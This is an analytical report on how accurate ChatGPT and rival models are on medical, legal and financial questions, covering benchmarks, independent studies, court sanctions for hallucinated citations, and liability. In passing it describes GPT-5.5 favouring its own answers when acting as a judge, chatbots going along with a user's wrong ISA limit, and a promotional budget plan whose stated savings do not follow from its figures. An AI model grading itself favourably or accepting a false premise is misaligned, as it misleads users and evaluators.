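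GPT-5.6 Sol improved much more on HealthBench Professional than on HealthBench. Its raw score on HealthBench Professional rose by 15.9 points, and almost none of the improvement came from answer length. On HealthBench, the raw score rose by only 1.2 points, from 50.9 to 52.1, and the other two thirds of the 3.6-point gain came from credit for shorter answers. OpenAI doesn't specify how much reasoning the models did for these tests. It used ChatGPT's lowest reasoning setting for safety tests and the highest for capability tests, and HealthBench could count as either.

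### Why the scores rose so little in May

GPT-5.5 Instant's gain of only 1.8 points on HealthBench is consistent with it making about half as many false claims on difficult questions, because models also lose points for other reasons. Suppose a model scores 50 out of 100, losing 4 points to false statements and 46 to omissions. Halving the false statements would raise its score to 52. OpenAI hasn't published the real split, but a model can lose many points by omitting a warning, failing to ask about the patient's other conditions or not telling someone to seek care.

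The grader can also miss false statements. Doctors write the criteria in advance, so a mistake that none of them anticipated may not lower the score. OpenAI's factuality grader has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalize omissions.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported fewer hallucinations for the earlier GPT-5.3 Instant, yet that model scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on all four versions of HealthBench, even after the length adjustment. The hallucination tests and HealthBench use different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fewer false claims don't necessarily make for better medical answers.

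GPT-5.5 Instant's scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional rose both with and without the length adjustment. A model that made fewer false claims simply by saying less would probably have lost points for completeness, so greater caution is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5.5 Instant's lower error rate on medical questions.

### OpenAI's health update of June 2026

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (18 June 2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, including symptoms, lab results, appointments and insurance. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant now performed about as well as its Thinking models on its most challenging health tests, which would considerably benefit people who use ChatGPT for free.

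The claim of parity is plausible, but it rests on a combined score from several tests, including HealthBench Professional, so the models may still differ on particular tasks. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* reports that research on earlier models gave mixed results. On radiology questions based on clinical guidelines, Proff and colleagues found that GPT-5 Instant answered 88.5% correctly and GPT-5 Thinking 96.5%. But when Iwabu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify patients' fitness for anaesthesia, the Instant version agreed with specialists in 75% of cases and the Thinking version in 68.8%.

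OpenAI also compared the model with physicians, who wrote answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They judged accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and usefulness for a health decision. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of physicians and older models on these criteria. They also found that it was less likely to miss warning signs, fail to ask for necessary context or ignore how healthcare works where the user lives.

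This is some of the best evidence that the model is useful, because doctors judged whole answers instead of counting errors. But the company was studying its own product, and the announcement's text doesn't give the size of the lead. The physicians also wrote replies to a conversation, which is only a small part of what they do for a patient.

A third result comes from automatic monitors that OpenAI runs on health conversations in ChatGPT. The share of answers with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% over two months, a period that includes the switch from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. The drop gives some evidence about average use, which OpenAI's hallucination tests in May did not measure, and makes it less likely that the improvement was confined to unusually hard prompts.

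The 71% and 52.5% figures measure different things, though. The 71% counts answers instead of claims, and it compares two periods in which people may have asked different questions. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in late May, so the figure may also cover more than one version. The company doesn't give the share of flagged answers at either date or say how often the monitors are wrong.

### An outside test of ChatGPT-5.5

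*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest independent test, which took place in July 2026. The researchers put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their public websites. Two thirds came from public patient enquiries, and the researchers wrote the rest. They divided the questions equally into low, moderate and high risk, where high risk meant that the person needed emergency care at once. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

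The website showed the name "ChatGPT-5.5", and the researchers couldn't tell whether the answers came from GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.5 Thinking or both.

Answers counted as acceptable if they were accurate, reasonably complete and safe, included the essential warning signs and recommended care that was urgent enough. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 88% of the questions, compared with 81% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74% for xAI's Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 reached 96% on low-risk questions, which supports its use for explaining a condition or a routine treatment. When the researchers asked it every question again about ten days later, 94% of its answers gave clinically equivalent advice, and only one contradicted the original answer.

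The results were worse where mistakes matter most:

| Risk | Acceptable answers from ChatGPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Low | 48 of 50 |
| Moderate | 45 of 50 |
| High | 39 of 50 |

In four of the 50 emergencies (8%), ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough. With so few cases, the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%.

Xiao and colleagues found a major factual error in only four of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers, but 18 answers were unacceptable. At least 14 of the 18 were therefore unacceptable for some other reason, such as an important omission, a missed warning sign or advice to wait too long, and correcting major factual errors would not have fixed them.

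The test had an artificial restriction that may have made ChatGPT look worse. If ChatGPT asked for more information, the researchers graded that first reply instead of answering its question. They also chose equal numbers of questions at each level of risk, so the 88% is not an estimate for ordinary respiratory questions.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of older models, including GPT-4o, in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. ChatGPT-5.5's 3.3% rate of major safety errors is lower, but the two studies used different questions and definitions, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to progress.

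### Doctors' own questions

Doctors also use chatbots, and their questions are harder to answer well. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians chose between pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models: GPT-5.5 (the Thinking model), Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty.

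OpenEvidence did best and GPT-5.5 worst on all five measures, including accuracy and completeness. For accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the rest as ties. The result suggests that a company can improve a medical AI system's answers considerably by adapting the system to its users.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the survey. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't. Answer length probably also affected the results. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each submission, hardly enough time to check many facts, so they may have taken detail as a sign of accuracy.

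The same preference could have helped GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's comparison with physicians. A doctor may well write a shorter answer than a chatbot, and OpenAI doesn't report the lengths.

Feng and colleagues also asked the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with those of the physicians, where 1 would be the same order and −1 the reverse. With only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones changes the correlation by a third, so the exact number means little. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any medical score that comes from a model grader. HealthBench's written criteria should leave the grader less room for such preferences, although Feng and colleagues criticise fixed criteria for assuming in advance what makes an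 answer good.

### Recognising an emergency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of ChatGPT for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini at the time, so the results are now out of date.

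The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played down the symptoms and whether something made it hard to get care. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency department.

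In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it advised waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. In a further 128 responses about classic emergencies (strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery), it never underestimated the urgency.

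The asthma answers show that an answer can be factually right and still dangerous. ChatGPT Health correctly described a carbon dioxide reading as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences and didn't need emergency care. A grader checking each statement against the web might find no error except perhaps in the final recommendation, which is more a judgement than a fact.

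ChatGPT Health also showed a crisis helpline banner inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this possibly the most serious failure they found, but a count of false claims would not include it.

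A second team disputes what the 52% shows. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant. They kept the medical facts the same and changed how the question was worded and how the model had to answer. The share of responses to the four emergency descriptions that counted as not urgent enough changed considerably:

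| Format | Emergencies rated as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original test format | 17% |
| A patient's own words, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |
| A patient's own words, answer as a single letter | 21% |

In all the prose answers that counted as failures, the models advised the patient to see someone the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a blood test was abnormal. The graders had to fit this advice into one of four categories and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who reviewed a small sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe, and disagreed with the original researchers about whether the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

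The objection is a strong reason not to treat the 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT misses. But it doesn't show that the models handle emergencies well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a new answer for each format, so they can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health.

In their tests, GPT-5.3 Instant's prose answers gave advice within the acceptable range in 82.5% of cases that included measurements, such as blood tests, but in only 65.8% of cases with symptoms alone. Most people at home have only symptoms to report. Adding instructions to think like a frontline clinician, and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention, raised the model's overall score from 74.2% to 90.0%, though the researchers tried this only once per case. Better instructions may therefore help as much as a new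 model does.

### People using a chatbot

In most of these tests, the model received a complete description of the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined what happens when ordinary people have to provide the description. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

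When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost at two points in the conversations. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants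 had little to help them choose.

GPT-4o and the other models also responded inconsistently to messages that differed only slightly in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to get emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models are now old, and the participants were imagining an illness, so they may have been less thorough than people with real symptoms. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, which OpenAI advertises as an improvement in GPT-5.5 Instant, and its physician reviewers agreed. But Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients reliably predicted how real people would do. Higher HealthBench scores are therefore weak evidence that people now make better decisions, and a similar trial with a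 current model would be much more informative.

Doctors can have the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone. People may miss part of the benefit of a more accurate model unless they also get better at using it.

### Correct answers that leave too much out

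An answer can also become less useful because the model adapts it to the person asking. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MIRA* with 60 low-risk questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine and when it is enough to observe an animal after a bite. They turned these into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Some used medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language.

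GPT-5.4 and four other models answered all the questions. When the wording suggested that the person knew little about medicine, the answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 of the answers for factual accuracy and found no errors, so a count of false claims would have given all 230 a perfect score.

The average effect was small, at 0.12 points on a five-point scale for missing information, but it went in the same direction for all five models. Differences between the models were larger than this effect. Xu and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade most of the answers, but its grades generally agreed with those of human reviewers. The study shows that simpler answers can leave out useful content, but it didn't test whether readers understood less or made worse decisions as a result.

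A model could use plain language and still give the exact temperature or number of days at which a symptom becomes dangerous. Xu and colleagues instructed the models to keep the medical content the same however the person wrote. This reduced the loss of information by about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only about 1% for GPT-5.4, and it made DeepSeek's answers slightly worse.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a larger imbalance between errors and omissions. It scores the potential harm from what an answer states separately from the potential harm from what it leaves out. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for statements and 1.13 for omissions, where a higher score is worse. Another AI model, Claude Opus, did the grading, and GPT-5.2's result narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis the researchers planned in advance. All six models tested still scored worse on omissions than on harmful statements,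 including those with the fewest harmful statements.

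## Legal and financial questions: invented citations and wrong figures

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and a language model can invent a decision, including its name, court and page reference. In finance, the typical mistake is a wrong or outdated figure, which looks like a correct one. The 52.5% figure covers law, finance and medicine together, and OpenAI published no separate result for law or finance.

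### What a legal hallucination looks like

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

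In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of these referred to real cases. The court concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief and had not checked it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observed that hallucinations now often misquote or misstate real cases, instead of citing "more easily recognizable fake cases".

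Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains why a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one. A search turns up the case, and a quick look may confirm that it concerns the right area of law. A lawyer has to read the decision to discover the error.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited in *Mata* | Search for the case |
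| Invented quotation from a real case | Most of the 16 quotations in *Fletcher* | Search the text of the decision |
| Real case, wrong outcome | The *Fletcher* brief cited a decision as reversing a penalty that it had upheld | Read the decision |
| Rule from the wrong place | A US insurance rule in an answer for someone in the UK | Know which country's law applies |
| Repealed rule | A Colorado law on hospital aid that ended in July 2025 | Check the current version |

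### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material in legal filings by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough.

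The total is a poor measure of how often models are wrong. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and bad advice that never reached a court. Charlotin also can't count the filings in which people used AI without such problems. He finds cases through referrals and searches, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

Charlotin logged fewer cases in each of the first three quarters of 2026, with 462 in the first, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He has logged 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible because the use of AI in court seems to be rising. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without a lawyer, a share that has risen every year since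 ChatGPT's release.

The fourth-quarter figure will probably grow, both because the quarter had five weeks left and because Charlotin appears to find some cases late. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, so he added 879 in about six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those belong to that period, and the rest would be older.

GPT-5.5 Instant probably had little to do with the decline before the autumn. Courts often rule months after a lawyer files a document, so many of the decisions from the second and third quarters must concern documents written before May.

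Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. In February, Elrod wrote that it was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin told Robert in November that there weren't "that many cases, all things considered". Both can be right, since a couple of thousand cases is very few for the world's courts, but each one takes up the time of a judge and the other side.

The people responsible for these errors don't always realise they are using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. According to the same report, most AI errors in court that year came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals.

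### A client who lost because of false citations

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, the most drastic ruling of early 2026, Judge Failla penalized a client for its lawyer's mistakes. A toy company had sued several sellers, including Affable Avenue, for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim. Failla wrote that another defendant's lawyer examined Feldman's brief and found at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words he had quoted.

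Feldman explained that he had given up an expensive legal database and could no longer verify some citations. He then asked the lawyer who had found the errors to check the corrected version. When the court demanded an explanation, he replied a day late, comparing lawyers to the scribes of ancient libraries and attributing to the *Mata* decision a sentence that came from a law firm's article about *Mata*.

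In August he submitted another brief with a false citation. He meant to cite a New York decision he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit, but the volume and page numbers he gave belonged to a criminal appeal and a dispute over the definition of "retail pet stores".

In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's submissions and entered a default judgment against it, so it lost without a decision on its arguments. In October a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. This appears to be the same case.

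Feldman described using several tools, and the court did not need to establish which one produced the errors, so the ruling is not evidence about ChatGPT in particular. Failla wrote that she did not oppose using AI for legal research, and she punished Feldman for repeatedly refusing to check the results. If his software had made half as many mistakes, the first brief would still have contained about ten false citations.

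### How accurate are legal answers?

Court cases reveal individual failures, but to estimate how common errors are, researchers have to ask several systems the same questions and grade every answer.

In an early study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested the AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. Some providers had promised legal citations free of hallucinations, but the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less than GPT-4. The researchers registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it later to get a more striking result. The models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

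*VLAIR* (2025), a study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared ChatGPT, three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers from a US firm on the same 200 legal research questions. Law firms supplied the questions, which were typical of their daily work, along with model answers. Vals AI put them to the four AI products in July 2025, and the lawyers answered without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

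ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and the legal tools scored between 78% and 81%. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The overall score also covered presentation.

The accuracy score is the percentage of available points earned, so 80% does not mean that four in five answers were correct. Graders gave an answer three points if it was essentially correct, two if it had minor errors or omissions, one if its flaws made it unreliable and none if it was wrong or missing. ChatGPT could have scored 80% by answering 160 questions perfectly and 40 completely wrong, or by giving 80 perfect answers and 120 with minor errors or omissions, which a lawyer would much prefer.

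The lawyers' lower score also makes their answers look worse than they were. They had fewer zero scores than the AI products, and Vals AI suspects that they lost points mainly because their answers were short. On one question about unlicensed brokers in California, they recognized from the wording that it was about selling securities and received full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% on it, because some took it to be about real estate and others missed the right provision.

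Another question was how many US states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial help. The model answer listed three, including Colorado, but Colorado's law expired on 1 July 2025, just as the test began. ChatGPT correctly found the two remaining states, though it cited an article instead of the laws. None of the specialised tools identified Colorado, so none mentioned the repeal. ChatGPT's access to the open web probably helped. It also did better than the specialised tools on questions that needed the latest information.

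Each question stated which jurisdiction's law to search, which made the test easier than real use, because people without legal training often leave this out. The test was also harder in that nobody could ask a follow-up question. Vals AI had a business relationship with at least one of the participants, and companies could withdraw their product before publication. The ChatGPT version tested, from July 2025, predates GPT-5, so GPT-5.5 Instant would probably score higher.

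Newer results are worse, partly because the tests are stricter. On HalluHard's legal questions, about a third of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failed even with web search. However, HalluHard also penalised true statements with bad citations, whereas Vals AI graded accuracy and sources separately.

Most people have simpler questions than lawyers do. In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked six AI tools about broadband that is slower than promised. ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI all overlooked the fact that only some providers have signed the voluntary code that lets customers leave without a penalty. Google's and Meta's tools also told users that they could leave any contract free of charge. A customer who believed this could be charged for cancelling early, and the answer would contain no invented court case to show that it was unreliable.

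### Questions about tax, pensions and savings

Many people now ask chatbots about money. A Lloyds Bank study found that 53% of UK adults use AI tools for help with savings, according to *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Which?, 2026). OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and other financial plans.

The September 2025 test had 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights. Experts at Which? rated each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. ChatGPT received 64% overall, ahead of only Meta AI at 55%. Perplexity came first with 71%.

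One question deliberately misstated the annual limit for ISAs, which are tax-free savings or investment accounts. It asked, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. A test that counts false claims may miss this error, because advice on how to divide £25,000 between cash and shares need not state the limit.

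In 2026 Which? put 15 common questions about personal finance to the free versions of five tools. These were the accuracy scores:

| Tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 67% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 58% |
| Perplexity | 58% |

ChatGPT recommended a product that did not exist when asked for the best savings rates. It also referred someone who was looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance did not mention the UK, ChatGPT relied on US websites and said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two years.

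The tools did better on questions with a settled answer that is easy to find online, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension is. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucinations, since these facts appear in many places. The best savings rate, by contrast, changes all the time, and many pages that mention it are out of date.

With only 15 questions, the ranking is not very reliable. Changing one answer from no marks to full marks would raise a tool's score by almost seven points, and ChatGPT was only nine points behind the leader. The scores also measure the quality of answers, so ChatGPT's 58% doesn't mean that 42% of its claims were false. OpenAI replied that it got different results when it repeated the test with search enabled.

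The Which? test shows that the free version of ChatGPT, which most people use, still made serious mistakes on ordinary questions in 2026. Which? does not identify which model produced the answers, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.5 Instant improved on its predecessor.

### Reading a figure from a document

Some financial questions ask for a number in a particular document, such as a company's annual report. The model can take the number from the document, but it has to choose the right row, year and unit. A report might show revenue of 4,812 for one year and 4,655 for the year before, in a table labelled "in millions". If the model gives the earlier year's figure or leaves out the word "million", a user who searches the report for the number will still find it and may be wrongly reassured.

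A question can be much easier to answer when it names the source. One of the Vals AI questions asked for two new dollar thresholds in a specific rule of the US regulator for futures markets, and all the AI products and the lawyers scored between 98% and 100%. Another question asked for the current limits on campaign donations and where to find them, but didn't name a document. ChatGPT gave no figure and suggested checking the election regulator's website, while the three legal tools all found the answer.

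Looking up two figures in a named rule is very easy, though. An investor may need to combine numbers from several pages of a long report and notice that the company changed its accounting method in between. GPT-5 scored about 70% on the FACTS questions about supplied documents. Those questions aren't specific to company reports, but the score is low enough that an investor should check important figures against the original.

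### ChatGPT's personal finance feature

Ten days after GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model, OpenAI began letting some users connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a preview for US subscribers to the Pro plan. The company extended the preview to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and debts at more than 12,000 institutions, but it can't move money.

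The feature uses GPT-5.5 Thinking by default, so the 52.5% reduction does not apply to it. OpenAI tested it on difficult personal finance tasks with the help of more than 50 finance professionals. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100, and the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines accuracy with overall answer quality, and OpenAI doesn't say how many answers contained a wrong figure.

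Access to someone's accounts removes one source of error, because the model no longer has to guess what they earn and spend. It can still miscalculate. In OpenAI's own sample answer, ChatGPT looks at a user's spending from 1 February to 9 May and proposes monthly limits that should save about $705 a month. The savings don't follow from the figures:

| Category | Spending over 98 days | Average per month | Proposed limit per month | Saving that follows | Saving in the plan |
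|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transport | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $2,150 | $668 | $544 to $652 | $16 to $124 | $125 |

The limits and another $30 from cancelled subscriptions would together save about $240 to $350 a month, at most half of the savings stated in the plan. ChatGPT also advises the user to transfer $500 to savings automatically every month, so someone who followed the plan exactly would be at least $150 short each month.

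The example is an advertisement, and OpenAI may have edited it or used invented data, so we can't tell from it how often such mistakes occur. But the error is easy to overlook, because the plan is detailed and sounds sensible, and its five savings do add up to $705. A grader that searches the web for evidence would find nothing about this person's restaurant bills, so it would have to redo the calculation to catch the mistake.

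### What half as many errors would change

A model that produces half as many false citations saves a careful lawyer little work, because a lawyer who doesn't know which citations are false has to check all of them. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes a minute to look up, the check takes 20 minutes whichever model wrote it. Reading the decisions to confirm what they say takes much longer, and a model with fewer false citations doesn't shorten that either.

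A lower error rate could lead to more false citations reaching courts if it made lawyers less careful. In a hypothetical example, an older model invents 40 out of 1,000 citations and lawyers check 80% of the citations, so eight false ones reach a court. A newer model invents only 19, but lawyers trust it more and check just half, so nine or ten get through.

Ordinary users with a tax question probably check answers much less, so they have more to gain from the reduction. If 1,000 people each ask for one figure, 40 receive a wrong one and only a tenth of those notice, 36 people act on a mistake. With 19 wrong answers, about 17 do. So 21 fewer wrong answers mean about 19 fewer people acting on a mistake, because few would have noticed the error.

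However, the newer model is no safer for people who still get a wrong figure. For example, a UK higher-rate taxpayer with a taxable gain of £10,000 from selling shares owes £2,400 at the current rate of 24%, but would have owed £2,000 at the 20% rate that applied until October 2024. An answer that used the old rate would look plausible, and the person might not discover the missing £400 until the tax authority asked for it, possibly with interest. In the Which? survey of September 2025, 47% of people who searched with AI said they trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent.

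In court, by contrast, an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Feldman's false citations came to light within days. This scrutiny protects the court more than the client, who may already have lost money or a good argument by the time a mistake is found. People who use legal advice outside court, for example to decide whether to sign a lease or accept a settlement, have no such opponent, much like the taxpayer.

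If GPT-5.5 Instant makes fewer errors because it searches more often, users should benefit most on figures that change every year, such as tax thresholds. The benefit should be smaller for legal arguments, which require more than finding the right court decision.

### Who bears the loss

OpenAI places much of the responsibility on the people who use its models. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Nobody may claim that the AI itself has professional credentials, and customers may not automate high-stakes legal, medical or financial actions without human review.

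The previous version, from October 2025, more broadly prohibited using OpenAI's services to provide such advice, for example on law or medicine, without a licensed professional. Some readers could have taken this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask them, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. The new wording is clearer because it refers to tools that provide advice to "others". A person who asks ChatGPT about their own lease or medicine does not seem to break the rule, but a company that sells an automated legal adviser might.

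This leaves individual users with little protection. OpenAI advertises ChatGPT's accuracy on medical, legal and financial questions but also warns that its finance feature is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". A tool can improve a great deal and still be unfit to replace a professional, but a user who follows a wrong answer can't expect OpenAI to pay. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes similar disclaimers from Google and Anthropic.

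Courts also hold the person who files a document responsible for it. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text, but dropped the idea after public comments. Elrod explained that existing rules already required lawyers to submit accurate information, and the court used its existing powers to fine the lawyer in *Fletcher*. At least one US state is more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to that state's court rules under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

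An explicit rule may help people without a lawyer, who are less likely to know what the general rules require. It won't help much against lawyers like Feldman, whom the judge had already warned directly.

Several lawsuits could shift some of the cost to AI companies. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI in Chicago over court filings by a woman who had settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. According to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then used ChatGPT to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and later to bring a new lawsuit. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

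In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending in October. Kalish points to a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services and seems to fit the allegations best. Nippon Life relied instead on an older law about individuals who practise without a licence, so it could lose for reasons that would not protect OpenAI in a better-prepared case.

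The insurer's main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged the woman to pursue a hopeless case and drafted the documents for it. Fewer hallucinated claims would not necessarily have prevented this, because a motion that cites only real decisions can still have no chance of success. A model that writes more convincing motions might make the problem worse for the other side.

A medical lawsuit is closer to the harm that a lower error rate should prevent. In July 2026, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He would presumably have to show that the advice caused the delay, which may be difficult if he had other reasons to wait.

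Legislators could give users a clearer right to compensation. In spring 2026 New York was considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let people harmed as a result sue. The bill would not obviously cover a chatbot that gives a wrong tax threshold without claiming to be an accountant. A review for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, discussed whether consumers should be able to get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, which they could not do when Which? published its 2026 test.

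## August to December 2026: later ChatGPT models on the same test

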